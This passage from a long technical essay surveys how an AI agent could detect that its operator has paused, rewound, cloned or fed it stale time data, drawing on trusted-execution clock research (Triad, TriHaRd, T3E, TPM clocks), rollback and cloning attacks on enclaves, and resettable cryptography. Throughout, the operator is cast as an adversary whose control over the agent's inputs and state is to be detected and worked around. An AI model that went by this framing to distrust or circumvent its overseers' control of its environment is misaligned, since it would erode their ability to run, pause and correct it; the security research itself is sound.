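The protocols do not help it tell these causes apart. Obleukhov says that Meta's servers send no error message when authentication fails, so to the client the failure looks the same as a lost packet. Ladd and Dansarie left error messages out of Roughtime because attackers can forge the unauthenticated ones in NTP and use them to make clients abandon a server or stop using authentication. Both decisions protect clients from false errors, but they also leave a missing reply unexplained.

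Silence is stronger evidence of concealment when honest operators rarely block such traffic. Many have ordinary reasons to block it, such as keeping a program off the internet for security. Suppose an operator concealing a pause always blocks the challenge, and honest operators block it with probability *b*. By Bayes' rule, silence multiplies the odds of concealment by 1/*b*. This factor is about 1.1 if honest operators block the challenge 90% of the time, and 100 if they block it 1% of the time.

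In the earlier example, the agent had read a record that directly followed its last one and put the chance of a concealed pause at 5.3%. Silence would change that figure as follows:

| Honest operators who block challenges | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a concealed pause |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 5.8% |
| 50% | 2 | 10% |
| 10% | 10 | 36% |
| 1% | 100 | 85% |

The agent should not multiply the odds of concealment again each time a retry fails. Roughtime recommends that clients wait one second after the first failure and 1.5 times as long after each further one, up to 24 hours. A client that follows this schedule sends about 30 requests in the first 72 hours without an answer. Thirty failures make random packet loss a very unlikely explanation, since a network that loses 1% of exchanges independently would produce three failures in a row only once in a million times. But an honest operator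 who blocks the first request as a matter of policy will block the other 29 too, so the later failures add almost no evidence of concealment.

The operator's past behaviour matters more. If the operator has forwarded a challenge every five minutes for a year, a general policy of blocking cannot explain why the answers suddenly stopped. The agent should then judge the silence by the chance that an honest operator would start blocking at that moment, or that a connection would fail for so long. If that chance is one in a thousand, the silence raises the odds of concealment by a factor of 1,000. If the operator has blocked every challenge from the start, the agent has no such comparison, and no answer from which to calculate an upper bound.

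## Clocks that keep running while the agent is stopped

After a challenge, the agent still doesn't know how much time passed between the server signing the answer and the agent reading it. A *local clock* can put an upper bound on that delay. A local clock is any counter or physical process that lets the agent measure elapsed time without outside help.

Suppose the clock reads c₁ when the agent sends its nonce and c₂ when it reads the answer, which the server dated T₁. The server signed after the agent sent the nonce, so the return leg is no longer than the whole exchange. If the clock runs slow by at most a fraction φ, then

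now ≤ T₁ + (c₂ − c₁)/(1 − φ).

This is the freshness claim, with a tolerance the agent can calculate. If the exchange takes 0.1 seconds on a clock that is at most 1% slow, the present is at most 0.101 seconds after T₁.

The same formula works for any later reading of the clock, so the agent can go without challenges for a while. *SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), a survey of the weaknesses of digital clocks, estimates that a cheap quartz clock cut off from its time server can drift by several minutes a day, and an oven-controlled one by a few seconds. A year without an answered challenge would add about 18 hours to the agent's uncertainty at three minutes a day, or about 18 minutes at three seconds a day.

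To provide this bound, the clock has to meet three requirements:

- It keeps counting while the agent is stopped, and while the power is off if the operator can cut it.
- The operator cannot set it back or slow it by more than φ.
- The agent reads it directly, because a reading that passes through the operator has a return leg of its own.

*T3E* (Hamidy, Philippaerts and Joosen, 2023) similarly requires enclaves to have an authentic source of time that nobody can replay, speed up, pause or slow down. The rule against speeding up protects the lower bound, because a fast clock makes the present look later than it is.

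A clock that stops with the agent is infinitely slow during the pause, so φ is 1 in the formula and there is no upper bound.

### Two clocks in one device

Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026), in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*, built a toolkit that gives an enclave both kinds of clock. It is for RISC-V, an open processor design, and they had cars in mind. One clock counts ticks since the device last restarted. The other counts only the ticks during which the enclave was running, which is useful for charging a driver by the hour for a feature. Whenever the enclave stops, trusted firmware updates the second clock:

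runtime = previous runtime + (tick at exit − tick at entry).

Suppose the device and the enclave both start at 11:00 on 1 March, and the operator stops the enclave at noon for 72 hours. When it resumes, the runtime clock reads 1 hour and the device clock reads 73 hours. The runtime clock is correct for billing, but an agent that used it to time a return leg would not detect the 72-hour delay.

The device clock resets to zero when the device restarts. If the operator switches the device off for 72 hours, an agent that saved its last reading may notice that the count has gone backwards. This shows that the device restarted, but not how long it was off.

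By default, any firmware running at the processor's highest privilege level can also write to the tick register. Wilde and colleagues reserve the register for the security monitor alone and assume that nobody can compromise the monitor or the hardware.

### Who can change a processor's cycle counter

Much of the research on this problem concerns Intel's SGX enclaves, and the obvious clock for them is the processor's cycle counter, which keeps running while the enclave is stopped. At 2.9 billion ticks a second, a 72-hour stop would add about 750 trillion ticks. However, the operator's software can often change the value that the enclave sees.

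According to Nasrullah and Anwar, Intel processors designed before 2011 had writable counters. Later ones have features for running virtual machines, which include an offset that privileged software can write. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, uses it to give each machine its own view of the counter. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025), in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, compared the protection in four designs:

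| Design | What it protects | Who can change the counter the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| SGX1 | One program | The operating system, which reads the counter for the enclave |
| SGX2 | One program | The operating system or hypervisor, but only while the enclave is interrupted |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Nobody unnoticed: a hypervisor's change causes an error when the machine resumes |
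| AMD SEV-SNP with SecureTSC | A whole virtual machine | Not the hypervisor: its changes do not affect a protected machine's counter |

An agent in either of the last two designs should therefore detect a 72-hour stop from its counter, provided the computer stays on. But the agent has to trust a whole operating system inside the protected area, which is much harder to check than one program. Researchers are also still finding attacks on these designs.

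### Knowing about an interruption but not its length

Operating systems constantly interrupt programs to share the processor. AEX-Notify, a recent addition to SGX, lets an enclave run its own code each time it resumes, so it can detect that it was interrupted. Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer (2023) point out in *Triad* that the enclave still cannot measure how long the interruption lasted. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2026) explain in *TriHaRd* that an attacker can hide an interruption of any length by setting the counter back to roughly where it was when the interruption began.

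Even so, this notification is enough to detect a pause on the return leg. While an SGX2 enclave runs without interruption, the operator's software cannot alter its counter. The enclave can send a nonce, wait for the answer and check whether it was interrupted. If it was not, the counter has measured the exchange correctly and the formula above gives a valid upper bound. Otherwise the enclave discards the answer and asks again. Fernandez and colleagues use this check on readings from other machines and describe the result as a transaction.

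Such an exchange is short enough to be practical. On their specially configured Linux system, the longest uninterrupted run lasted about 1.58 seconds, while a public Roughtime server took an average of 143 milliseconds to answer. Bettinger and colleagues later modelled the uninterrupted runs as lasting 10 milliseconds, 532 milliseconds or 1.59 seconds with equal probability. Under that model, an exchange that began immediately after an interruption would finish before the next one about two times in three.

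The bound holds only until the next interruption, which could be the 72-hour pause, so the agent has to use the date within the same uninterrupted run or check again. An operator who interrupts every exchange can prevent the agent from completing one, but cannot make it accept an old answer.

This depends on the processor reporting every interruption. If an operator could freeze the electrical signal that drives both the processor and its counter, the enclave would stop without any interruption to report. In Triad's threat model, the attacker controls the software and the network, but not the processor's internal workings.

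### Triad's cluster of three

Asking an outside server after every interruption would be slow. On a standard Linux system, Fernandez and colleagues recorded 1,000 interruptions in about four seconds. Their special configuration stretched this to more than ten minutes. Triad reduces the need for outside answers further by having three enclaves on a local network ask one another for the time:

1. Each enclave reads its counter many times per millisecond and stores the resulting time.
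2. After an interruption, it marks the stored time as tainted and stops giving it to other programs.
3. It asks the other two enclaves in turn. An enclave whose own time is untainted replies with it.
4. If the reply is later than the stored time, the enclave adopts it. If it is earlier, the enclave moves its own time forward by the smallest possible step, so that its clock never goes backwards.
5. If the other two are also tainted, it asks an outside time server.

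During an interruption, the operator can change the counter's speed as well as its value. Each enclave therefore compares the counter with the number of additions the processor can perform in two milliseconds, and shuts down if they differ by more than 5%.

In a 500-second test, the enclaves took about 307 million readings from their own counters, 1,730 from one another and one from the outside server. The three clocks had average errors of 420, 84 and −180 microseconds, and the largest single error was 28 milliseconds. Fernandez and colleagues recommend treating events within tens of milliseconds of each other as simultaneous.

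If the operator stops one enclave for 72 hours, the other two keep counting, and the first reply after the restart is dated 4 March. If the operator stops all three, they all resume with tainted clocks and have to request the time from the outside server. The operator can block that request, and Triad then produces no time. Its designers assumed that an attacker would be reluctant to cause long outages, but an operator concealing a pause causes one deliberately.

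Alder, Scopelliti and colleagues (2023) sorted the clocks available to enclaves into five levels. The Triad paper describes the top four. The weakest of these guarantees only that its time never goes backwards. The next is a trusted remote clock whose messages an attacker can delay, followed by a clock that an attacker can delay only by interrupting the enclave. The best kind cannot be interrupted or delayed. Fernandez and colleagues put Triad one level below the best. Since a concealed pause is an interruption, only a clock at the top level would rule it out without help from another party.

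### Delays that corrupt the calibration

An enclave has to learn how many ticks make a second before it can use the counter as a clock. In Triad, it asks the outside server to wait for a chosen time before replying, and counts the ticks until the reply arrives. Triad's code was not public, so Bettinger and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. It compares requests for an immediate reply with requests for a reply after one second:

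ticks per second = (ticks for the one-second request − ticks for the immediate request) / 1 second.

Ordinary network delay appears in both terms and cancels out, but an attacker can delay one kind of message and not the other, so the added delay doesn't cancel. Encryption hides the requested wait, but the attacker can work it out from how long the server takes to reply.

Bettinger and colleagues ran three enclaves and the time server on one 32-core machine, whose counter really made 2,900 million ticks a second. They added a tenth of a second to selected replies for one of the enclaves:

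| Replies delayed | Calibrated ticks per second | Effect on the enclave's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Those after a one-second wait | 3,191 million | Loses 91 milliseconds a second |
| Immediate ones | 2,610 million | Gains 113 milliseconds a second |

In the first attack, the enclave treats 1.1 seconds' worth of ticks as one second, so its clock runs about 9% slow. Comparing the counter with the processor's additions does not reveal the error, because the counter's speed has not changed and only the conversion from ticks to seconds is wrong.

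The slow clock is the dangerous one for freshness. When interruptions were frequent, replies from the other enclaves kept its error within about 150 milliseconds. But Triad checks the time only after an interruption, and an attacker who controls the operating system can prevent interruptions. If the enclave ran uninterrupted for 72 hours, its clock would fall about six and a half hours behind, or 9%. An operator could then slow a beacon's feed by the same 9%, and the agent would see no discrepancy.

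The fast clock did more damage to the other enclaves. For the first 104 seconds of the test, the two honest enclaves were rarely interrupted and kept reasonable time. The researchers then began interrupting them often, and both jumped forward by about 35 milliseconds to match the corrupted clock. They kept jumping after later interruptions because Triad always adopts the later time. An honest enclave that has jumped ahead can pass the error to others.

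Even without an attack, the cluster followed its fastest member. The clocks typically drifted by about 110 microseconds a second, compared with the usual allowance of 15 for computers that synchronise over the internet.

### The repairs in TriHaRd

TriHaRd, by several of the same researchers, changes the protocol in four main ways:

- *Longer calibration.* The enclave measures its counter between two server messages about 100 seconds apart, so a delay of a tenth of a second has much less effect. Afterwards it makes only small corrections.
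- *Checks without copying.* Enclaves compare clocks but never adopt one another's time. Each side must find the other's clock consistent with its own, and no interruption may occur during the exchange.
- *Regular checks.* An enclave that has gone 1.5 seconds without an interruption marks its own time as tainted and checks it again.
- *A limit on jumps.* If the counter advances by more than 100 microseconds during an interruption, the enclave raises an alarm.

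The protocol tolerates f dishonest machines out of 2f + 1, such as one out of three. Bettinger and colleagues tested it on a 32-core machine and on four virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, three for the enclaves and one for the time server. They simulated a 30-millisecond round trip to the server. The Azure machines lacked part of AEX-Notify, so the enclaves on them inferred interruptions from gaps in the counter.

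Without an attack, TriHaRd's clocks stayed within 50 microseconds of the reference on the single machine and within a millisecond on Azure, where Triad's errors reached several seconds. On the single machine, TriHaRd could supply timestamps at least 99.98% of the time.

The researchers then attacked one of the three enclaves by slowing its clock and making its counter jump forward just before each check. The largest slowdown that escaped detection was 0.2 million ticks a second, compared with 291 million under Triad. A clock slowed by 0.2 million ticks out of 2,900 million loses about 69 microseconds a second, or roughly 100 microseconds in the 1.5 seconds between checks. The attacker has to make up this loss in one jump, and a larger jump would set off the alarm. The attacked clock stayed within 130 microseconds of the true time, but the repeated interruptions made it available only 60%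 of the time. Several smaller jumps would let the attacker slow the clock further but would make it unavailable even more often. An enclave with a fast clock failed the checks and stopped supplying the time.

These results do not cover an operator who controls all three machines. Such an operator could stop all three for 72 hours and set their counters back so that they still agreed when they resumed. As the protocol is described, the machines might then pass one another's checks until their next exchange with the outside server, which happens about every minute. If the operator blocks that exchange, the enclaves have no independent clock to compare with.

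### Clocks in separate security chips

A clock outside the processor keeps running while the enclave is stopped. Many computers have a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip or equivalent firmware that holds secret keys and can sign readings of its own clock. Hamidy and colleagues used a TPM as the clock for an SGX enclave. The enclave includes a nonce in each request and checks the signature on each reading, so the operator cannot replay an old reading.

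The request and the answer still pass through the operating system, however, so the operator can delay them. Signed readings are also slow. On three machines, they took between about 30 and 400 milliseconds on average, depending on the chip and the signature method. T3E therefore uses each reading several times, up to a limit:

maximum uses = average time per reading / average time per operation.

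If a reading takes 280 milliseconds and an operation takes one millisecond, the enclave may use the reading 280 times before it waits for a new one. An operator who delays the readings slows the program down, and its users may notice. But the limit is on operations, not time. If the operator stops the enclave for 72 hours after the 100th use, the enclave can use the same reading another 180 times when it resumes. Fernandez and colleagues similarly object that the error can grow without bound if the program's client never gives up waiting.

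The owner can also speed up or slow down the chip's clock, as the tpm2-tools manual page *tpm2_clockrateadjust(1)* describes. Both papers by Bettinger and colleagues cite the TPM specification for a drift of up to 32.5% in either direction when an attacker misconfigures the chip. At the slowest setting, a 72-hour pause appears to last 48.6 hours. An agent that knows the possible error can infer from a reading of 48.6 hours that between about 37 and 72 hours have passed, so the clock is still useful for detecting a three-day pause. In the formula for the return leg, φ becomes 0.325, so an exchange that appears to take 0.4 seconds took at most 0.6.

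A power cut is a bigger problem. According to tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock(1)*, the chip counts the milliseconds it has been powered on, as well as its resets and restarts. If the operator switches the computer off for 72 hours, the clock does not include those hours, but the reset count should rise. As with AEX-Notify, the agent would learn that it had been interrupted but not for how long.

The owner can also set the clock ahead of the true time. Arch Linux's *tpm2_setclock(1)* describes a command that sets it to a future time, with authorisation from the owner or the platform. An honest owner could use this to correct the clock after a power cut, but an agent that distrusts the owner can't rely on the chip's reading alone as a lower bound on the current time either.

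### Tampering beneath the software

Nasrullah and Anwar argue that research on secure time has concentrated on network messages and neglected the hardware and software that keep time inside the device. Most computers count the vibrations of a quartz crystal, whose frequency changes with temperature. Someone with physical access can heat the crystal with a laser to change the clock's speed without leaving a digital trace. On some systems, privileged software can also change the clock's speed by using a power-saving feature to alter the processor's frequency without updating the figure used to convert ticks into seconds.

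Some enclaves have better access to a clock than SGX enclaves do. Arm's TrustZone gives its protected software a secure counter and timer that the ordinary operating system cannot reach. But this clock is only as secure as the protected software. The survey counts 50 known vulnerabilities in OP-TEE, a widely used system for TrustZone, seven of them critical.

Nasrullah and Anwar propose a fixed-frequency counter that every program can read directly but no software can write to. A separate processor, outside the control of untrusted software, would synchronise it with network time. This would largely meet the requirements that the operator cannot reset the clock and that the agent can read it directly. The counter would still need a battery to keep running through a power cut, and protection from anyone with physical access to its crystal. The operator might also delay the network time sent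 to the separate processor.

### Computation as a clock

A long calculation can also serve as a clock. Landerreche and colleagues proved the age of a record with *verifiable delay functions*, whose steps have to run one after another. One common method starts with a number x and squares it repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N:

x → x² → x⁴ → x⁸ → … (mod N).

After k steps the result is x raised to the power 2ᵏ, modulo N. Without the factors of N, there is no known shortcut.

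The finished calculation gives only a lower bound on the elapsed time, set by the speed of the fastest possible machine. An upper bound would require a minimum speed, but an operator can stop the machine altogether. Suppose the agent has completed 60 million steps and the fastest possible machine does a million a second. At least a minute has passed since the agent started, but it could have been three days.

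Triad's count of additions can put an upper limit on elapsed time only because the enclave knows that it ran without interruption. Without interruptions, the processor's speed is predictable. In 10,000 measurements on a processor core fixed at its maximum frequency, Bettinger and colleagues counted about 632,000 additions in each interval of roughly five milliseconds. Excluding two outliers, the standard deviation was 2.9 additions, or about five parts per million. Such a count can time an exchange very precisely, but it does not measure time that passed while the enclave was stopped.

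### Charge that fades without power

A physical process can continue when every electronic counter has stopped. When a memory chip loses power, the charge that holds its contents drains away. In a simple model, the voltage after time t is

V(t) = V₀ e^(−t/τ),

where V₀ is the starting voltage and τ depends on the chip and its temperature. A memory cell loses its contents when the voltage falls below a threshold, and the threshold varies from cell to cell. A device can fill its memory with a known pattern, lose power, and estimate how long it was off from the share of cells that have changed when it restarts.

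Rahmati, Salajegheh and colleagues (2012) built this kind of timer in *TARDIS*, for devices without batteries such as contactless cards and electronic passports. Depending on the hardware, it could measure power cuts lasting from seconds to several hours. They described it as coarse, like an hourglass, and named temperature and differences between chips as the main sources of error. Charge drains more slowly in the cold, so an operator who cools the chip can make a long power cut look shorter.

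There is also a maximum length of power cut that the timer can measure. Once every cell that is going to change has changed, a cut of 72 hours looks the same as one of 720. The agent then knows only that the power was off for at least several hours, but that is enough to contradict an operator who shows it the beacon output from the minute after the power went off as if it were current.

The operator can avoid this by leaving the power on and stopping only the agent, because the memory then keeps its charge. The cycle counter and the security chip have the opposite weakness, since they count only while the power is on. A device with both a protected counter and a decay timer could detect either kind of stop, provided the agent resumes on the same device and from the state in which it stopped ("When the agent can be rewound or its checks are run for it").

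## When the agent can be rewound or its checks are run for it

An operator who can copy the agent's memory can also *rewind* the agent, which means restoring it to a saved earlier state so that it runs again from there. The agent then forgets everything it learned after that point, and it may generate the same nonce twice.

### An old answer to a repeated nonce

Computers usually calculate their random numbers with a generator, which computes a long sequence from some unpredictable starting data. If the operator restores the generator's memory along with the rest of the agent, the sequence resumes from the saved point.

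Suppose the agent has read an answer dated 11:58 on 1 March, and the operator saves its whole state at 12:02. At 12:03 the agent generates a nonce, the operator forwards it, and the server returns it signed and dated. On 4 March, the operator restores the saved state. The agent generates the same nonce, and the operator gives it the server's 12:03 answer from 1 March. The signature is valid and the nonce matches, so the agent calculates that at most five minutes have passed since it read the 11:58 answer, when in fact 72 hours and five minutes have passed.

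The two-answer bound assumed that the server could not sign a nonce before the agent sent it. Here the server signed it three days before the restored agent sent it, so the bound is false. Delaying an answer on its way back to the agent does less damage, because the agent still has a correct bound on an earlier moment and the next challenge reveals the delay. After a rewind, however, the next nonce may also be a repeat. If the agent ran for eight hours after the save and sent a challenge every five minutes, the operator has 96 answers to reuse. The agent generates a nonce that the server has never signed only after these run out.

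Even if the operator gives the restored agent different work in the meantime, the nonces will repeat unless the generator mixes in the new inputs.

### Virtual machines that reused their randomness

Ristenpart and Yilek (2010) showed in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* that ordinary software repeats random numbers in this way. They worked with virtual machines, simulated computers running on real ones. The software that manages a virtual machine can take a snapshot, a copy of the machine's entire state including memory, and restart the machine from that snapshot as often as the owner likes.

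Researchers opened a web browser, took a snapshot of the machine, and ran it from that snapshot twice, visiting a different server each time. To set up an encrypted connection, the browser chose a secret random value and sent it to the server in encrypted form. Firefox sent both servers the same secret in all three trials, on Windows and on Linux, which would let either server decrypt the other's connection. The secrets differed if someone moved the mouse far enough before connecting, because Firefox added new randomness after every 100 mouse events. An agent that gets all its inputs from the operator has no user to supply that randomness.

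They also tested Apache, a widely used web server, which adds the time, a process number and part of its working memory to its random number generator before each connection. Between restarts from the same snapshot, the time was the main input that could differ. If the server's clock showed the same time for two connections, the server could use the same random number to sign two different messages. With DSA, the signature method in the test, that is enough to work out the server's secret key.

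For each setting, Ristenpart and Yilek started the machine five times from one snapshot, which gave ten pairs of runs to compare:

| Virtual machine software | Clock synchronised after restart | Real computer rebooted before each run | Pairs with repeated signing randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMware | No | No | 6 of 10 |
| VMware | No | Yes | 1 of 10 |
| VirtualBox | Yes | No | 10 of 10 |
| VirtualBox | Yes | Yes | 10 of 10 |
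| VMware | Yes | No | 0 of 10 |
| VMware | Yes | Yes | 3 of 10 |

Synchronising the clock often didn't help because the server began answering connections before the clock was corrected. In the one setting with no repeats, the correction came first. An agent can't rely on this protection, because it would need the correct time to generate the new nonce it would use to learn the time.

Taking random numbers from the operating system is not a reliable fix, because the snapshot includes the system's random number generator. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) reports cases in which Linux produced the same bits each time it resumed from one snapshot. Ristenpart and Yilek thought it better to connect the generator to hardware or another source outside the virtual machine.

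They also proposed a way to limit the damage from bad randomness. Before using a random value R, a program combines it with the other data d for the operation, using a keyed hash function called HMAC:

R′ = HMAC(R, d).

If R repeats but d differs, R′ will differ too. For the agent's nonce, d could include the latest beacon output or the previous answer from a time server, as in Roughtime. But after a rewind, the operator can deliver the same beacon output and answer again, so R′ repeats as well.

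Enclaves are better placed to generate fresh nonces after being rewound. Dang, Dinh and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding*, note that Intel's SGX gives enclaves a function for generating unbiased random numbers. If these come from the processor's hardware, restoring a saved file does not repeat them. The agent must still avoid saving a nonce that is waiting for an answer, because the operator could restore the file and supply the old answer.

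### Proofs that survive a reset

Cryptographers began studying this problem with smart cards. Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000), in *Resettable Zero-Knowledge*, observed that disconnecting the power can return an ordinary card to its initial state, including its random numbers. They gave the example of a card that proves a public number z has a square root modulo n, without revealing the root x:

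1. The card picks a random r and sends r² mod n.
2. The card reader sends back a bit, 0 or 1.
3. The card replies with r if the bit is 0, and with xr mod n if it is 1.

Either reply alone reveals nothing about x. But a reader that resets the card between two runs can send 0 in one and 1 in the other to obtain r and xr. Dividing xr by r gives x. Canetti and colleagues designed proofs that don't reveal the secret, however often someone resets the card. Bellare et al. (2001) examined the same threat to protocols for proving identity.

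The card gives a proof, whereas the agent checks one. In *Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) asked whether a cheat could make a checker accept a false statement by resetting it so that it reuses the same random choices. They constructed protocols that prevent this for any statement whose truth has a short, checkable proof. The protocols assume that the cheat has limited computing power and that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.

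This result does not make the agent's challenge reliable. Whether a number has a square root modulo n never changes, so a checker that accepts a correct proof twice makes no mistake. But the statement "the server signed this after I asked" can be true in the first run and false in the second, so a checker that accepts the same signature in both runs can be wrong the second time.

Barak and colleagues also found that much less is possible against a cheat with unlimited computing power. A checker has a fixed supply of random bits but can be reset any number of times, so in some run it must use "very little truly new randomness". In that run, the cheat can largely predict what the checker will do.

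Goyal and Sahai's *Resettably Secure Computation* extends the positive results from proofs to any joint calculation by two parties, one of whom can reset the other. Its definition of security lets the resetting party run the calculation as many times as it likes, which reveals too much for some tasks. In the millionaires' problem, two people want to find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. If one of them can keep resetting the other's device and entering new amounts, that person can find the other's wealth by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. With a million possible values, this takes about 20 runs.

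Limiting how many times a program can run requires something the user cannot restore to an earlier state. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, in *One-Time Programs*, explain that software alone cannot do this because it "can always be copied and run again". They use a small memory device that holds two keys and one tamper-proof bit. When the user asks for a key, the device checks that the bit is 0, sets it to 1 and releases the key. After that, it releases nothing more. An agent needs similar physical memory to recognise that it has been rewound.

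### Rolling back and copying enclaves

An enclave stores any data it will need after a restart on the owner's disk. It encrypts, or *seals*, this data so that the owner cannot read or alter it. The owner can still return an older sealed file, and the enclave cannot tell that a newer one exists.

*The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) surveys how 29 blockchain systems that use enclaves deal with this, and distinguishes two attacks. In a *rollback*, the operator restarts an enclave with an old file. In *cloning*, the operator runs two copies of the same enclave and gives them different inputs. Suppose an agent in an enclave reads an answer dated 4 March and seals this date as its new lower bound. After a rollback, it has only its earlier bound of 1 March. With cloning, only the copy that received the answer has the 4 March bound.

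Cloning also weakens evidence from the agent's own checks. In the earlier example, the agent would have noticed a concealed pause by now half the time. Because it had noticed nothing, it could lower its estimate of the chance of a pause from 5.3% to 2.7%. But suppose the operator runs ten copies, each with an independent 50% chance of noticing a pause, and keeps one that does not. The chance that all ten notice is 1 in 1,024, so the operator can almost always find a copy to keep. A surviving copy that suspects the operator of doing this should therefore leave its estimate at about 5.3%.

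Wilde and colleagues found that five of the 29 systems were vulnerable, four to cloning alone and one to both attacks. They sorted the defences into four groups, and many systems use more than one:

| Defence | Systems | What it can prevent | What it assumes about outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enclave keeps no changing state | 16 | Rollback | Nothing |
| The enclave makes a new key each time it starts | 7 | Cloning | Someone keeps a consistent register of current keys, unless clones are harmless |
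| A fixed group of clients compares states | 2 | Rollback | The clients are online and trust one another |
| A ledger records or orders the states | 21 | Both, if the program makes no random choices | At least one honest ledger node can reach the enclave or its client |

An agent that keeps no state has nothing to roll back, but it also can't remember the latest date it has seen. A new key distinguishes two enclaves because each enclave generates its own key and keeps it in protected memory. Two copies of an ordinary virtual machine would have the same key if they were made from a snapshot taken after the key was generated.

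FastKitten runs contracts on Bitcoin with a fixed group of clients. In each round, every client signs its input together with the previous state, and the enclave continues only if that state matches its own. An enclave that the operator has rolled back will therefore stop. But if the contract is a lottery, the operator can run two up-to-date copies and publish whichever result it prefers.

An enclave can rebuild its state after a restart by reading every block of a ledger, or it can keep its state on the ledger, as Ekiden does. It can also attach the number of the latest block it has read to each answer. Rebuilding from the blocks works only if the enclave can reach at least one honest node, but the operator controls all the enclave's connections.

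Wilde and colleagues point out that block numbers let the enclave's clients take over this responsibility. A client with an honest connection compares the block number in the answer with the latest block and rejects the answer if its block is old. Some systems let the client specify a range of acceptable blocks, but the operator can then roll the enclave back to any state within that range. The check protects the client, but the enclave may never detect that it is behind.

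### A new reply with old contents

One attack in *The Forking Way* shows a further limit on nonces. Phala is a blockchain whose enclaves answer queries about a contract's state. The client includes a nonce with each query, and the enclave returns it with the answer.

Wilde and colleagues set up a contract on a local test network with a single value, initially false. They started a second copy of the enclave, cut it off from new blocks, and then changed the contract's value to true. When a client requested the value, they forwarded the request to the isolated copy. It returned "false" along with the correct nonce, so the client could not tell which copy had responded.

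The nonce proved that the enclave had replied after the client asked, but not that its information was up to date. The same applies when an agent asks an outside party for the latest block or the latest version of a file. If that party's information is out of date, a new nonce will not reveal it. The researchers recommended adding the block number to each reply. The client would then have to compare that number with an independent view of the ledger.

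### Counters that only go up

A *monotonic counter* is a number stored in hardware that software can increase but never decrease. To prevent rollbacks, an enclave increases the counter each time it saves its state to a file, and it stores the new count in that file. If the enclave restarts with a file numbered 8 while the counter reads 11, the file is out of date.

Counters can also detect clones. In the Proof of Luck protocol, each enclave increases the counter before drawing a random number and checks it again at the end. If the operator runs several copies, they all increase the same counter, so all but one will find an unexpected value.

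A counter could also keep nonces from repeating. The agent would increase it before each challenge and include the new value in the nonce, so a rewound agent would still produce a different nonce. This works only if the agent can read the counter directly. If the operator's software can replay an old reading, the agent would need another new nonce to check it.

A hardware counter requires no outside party, but the agent depends on the hardware. Wilde and colleagues consider counters impractical against rollbacks because they wear out and most platforms no longer support them. A counter also doesn't measure time. If the agent made its last save at noon on 1 March and the operator stops it for 72 hours, the file and the counter still match on 4 March. An enclave can't use a counter to check whether it has received every block on a ledger, either.

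### Who does the checking

The earlier sections describe an agent that checks signatures, hashes and nonces itself. A language model usually cannot do this. It receives and produces text, and any program it uses to check a signature runs on a computer that someone else controls.

If the operator controls that computer, they can send the words "signature valid" without checking anything. This undermines the lower bound as well as the upper one. The operator can make up random-looking digits, put next year's date on them and tell the model that the signature is valid. A beacon's 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs protect against forgery only if the reader can check the output.

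A model could do some checks in its own written reasoning. To check the work behind a Bitcoin block, it would have to apply the hash function SHA-256 twice to an 80-byte header, which takes 192 rounds of simple arithmetic. At the difficulty of November 2026, the result should begin with about 79 zero bits. If the model does the arithmetic correctly, deceiving it with a false header would take an operator about as much computation as producing a real block. Checking a typical digital signature takes far more arithmetic. Even the hash calculation is reliable only if the operator runs the model unaltered and does not edit its reasoning.

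Rewinding a language model is also easy. Its memory of a conversation is normally the text of that conversation, so the operator can return to an earlier point by deleting what came later. The program that runs the model makes the random choices between possible words. If the operator repeats the text and those choices, the model can produce the same nonce again.

Software in an enclave can do its own checking with its own keys. The processor can also sign a statement of which program is running, so outsiders can confirm it. The operator still controls the software's inputs and can stop or reset the machine. Karanjai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments*, found that all the uses they examined also assume the hardware maker is honest. If an operator made its own processors, outsiders would need to trust it as the maker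 too.

A language model could have the same protection if it ran inside an enclave with the programs that do its checking. Putting only the signature checker in an enclave isn't enough if its result reaches the model as ordinary text, because the operator can change the text on the way.

A person with a watch, by contrast, can time an exchange with an outside server and reject an answer that took three days. Nobody can restore the person's memory to an earlier state, and the watch keeps running while messages are delayed. Even a watch that loses three minutes a day would be only nine minutes slow after those three days. The person can also look directly at a physical object, such as the statue in the earlier example.

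| | Model with no protected hardware | Software with its own keys in an enclave | Person with a watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public records as a lower bound | Only if it can do the check itself and the operator does not interfere | Yes | Yes, with a trusted device |
| A nonce that will not repeat | No guarantee | Yes, with hardware randomness and no saved unanswered nonces | Yes, for example by rolling dice |
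| Upper bound from a timed answer | No | Yes, with a clock the operator cannot stop or reset | Yes, with a trusted device to check the answer |
| Protection from rewinding | None | Needs a protected counter or an honest outsider | Nobody can rewind a person |

The person still needs a trusted device to check a signature, because few people can do the calculation by hand. Someone could also set the person's watch back while they sleep. If the person types the correct date into a conversation with a language model, the model cannot distinguish those words from ones the operator wrote.

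## How hard it is to keep an AI agent in an old world

The random bits from 72 hours of NIST's beacon take up less space than a typical phone photograph, so an operator can easily store and replay them ("Why a saved record is as convincing as a new one"). But many AI agents can also search the web, and the operator then has to make every page they see fit the false date. Suppose an agent restarts at noon on 4 March, believing it is noon on 1 March, and looks up a football league table. If the table includes the result of a match played on 3 March, the agent can conclude that it is at least 3 March.

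A league table has no signature, so the operator could have made it up. But an operator concealing a pause wants the present to look earlier than it is, so inventing later news would gain them nothing.

Researchers who test AI forecasters work on the same problem openly. Waiting for future events takes weeks or months, so they often ask about past events and try to show the agent only what people knew before a chosen date, the *cutoff*. They call it *leakage* when later information gets through, and several groups have measured how often this happens.

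### Searching with a date limit

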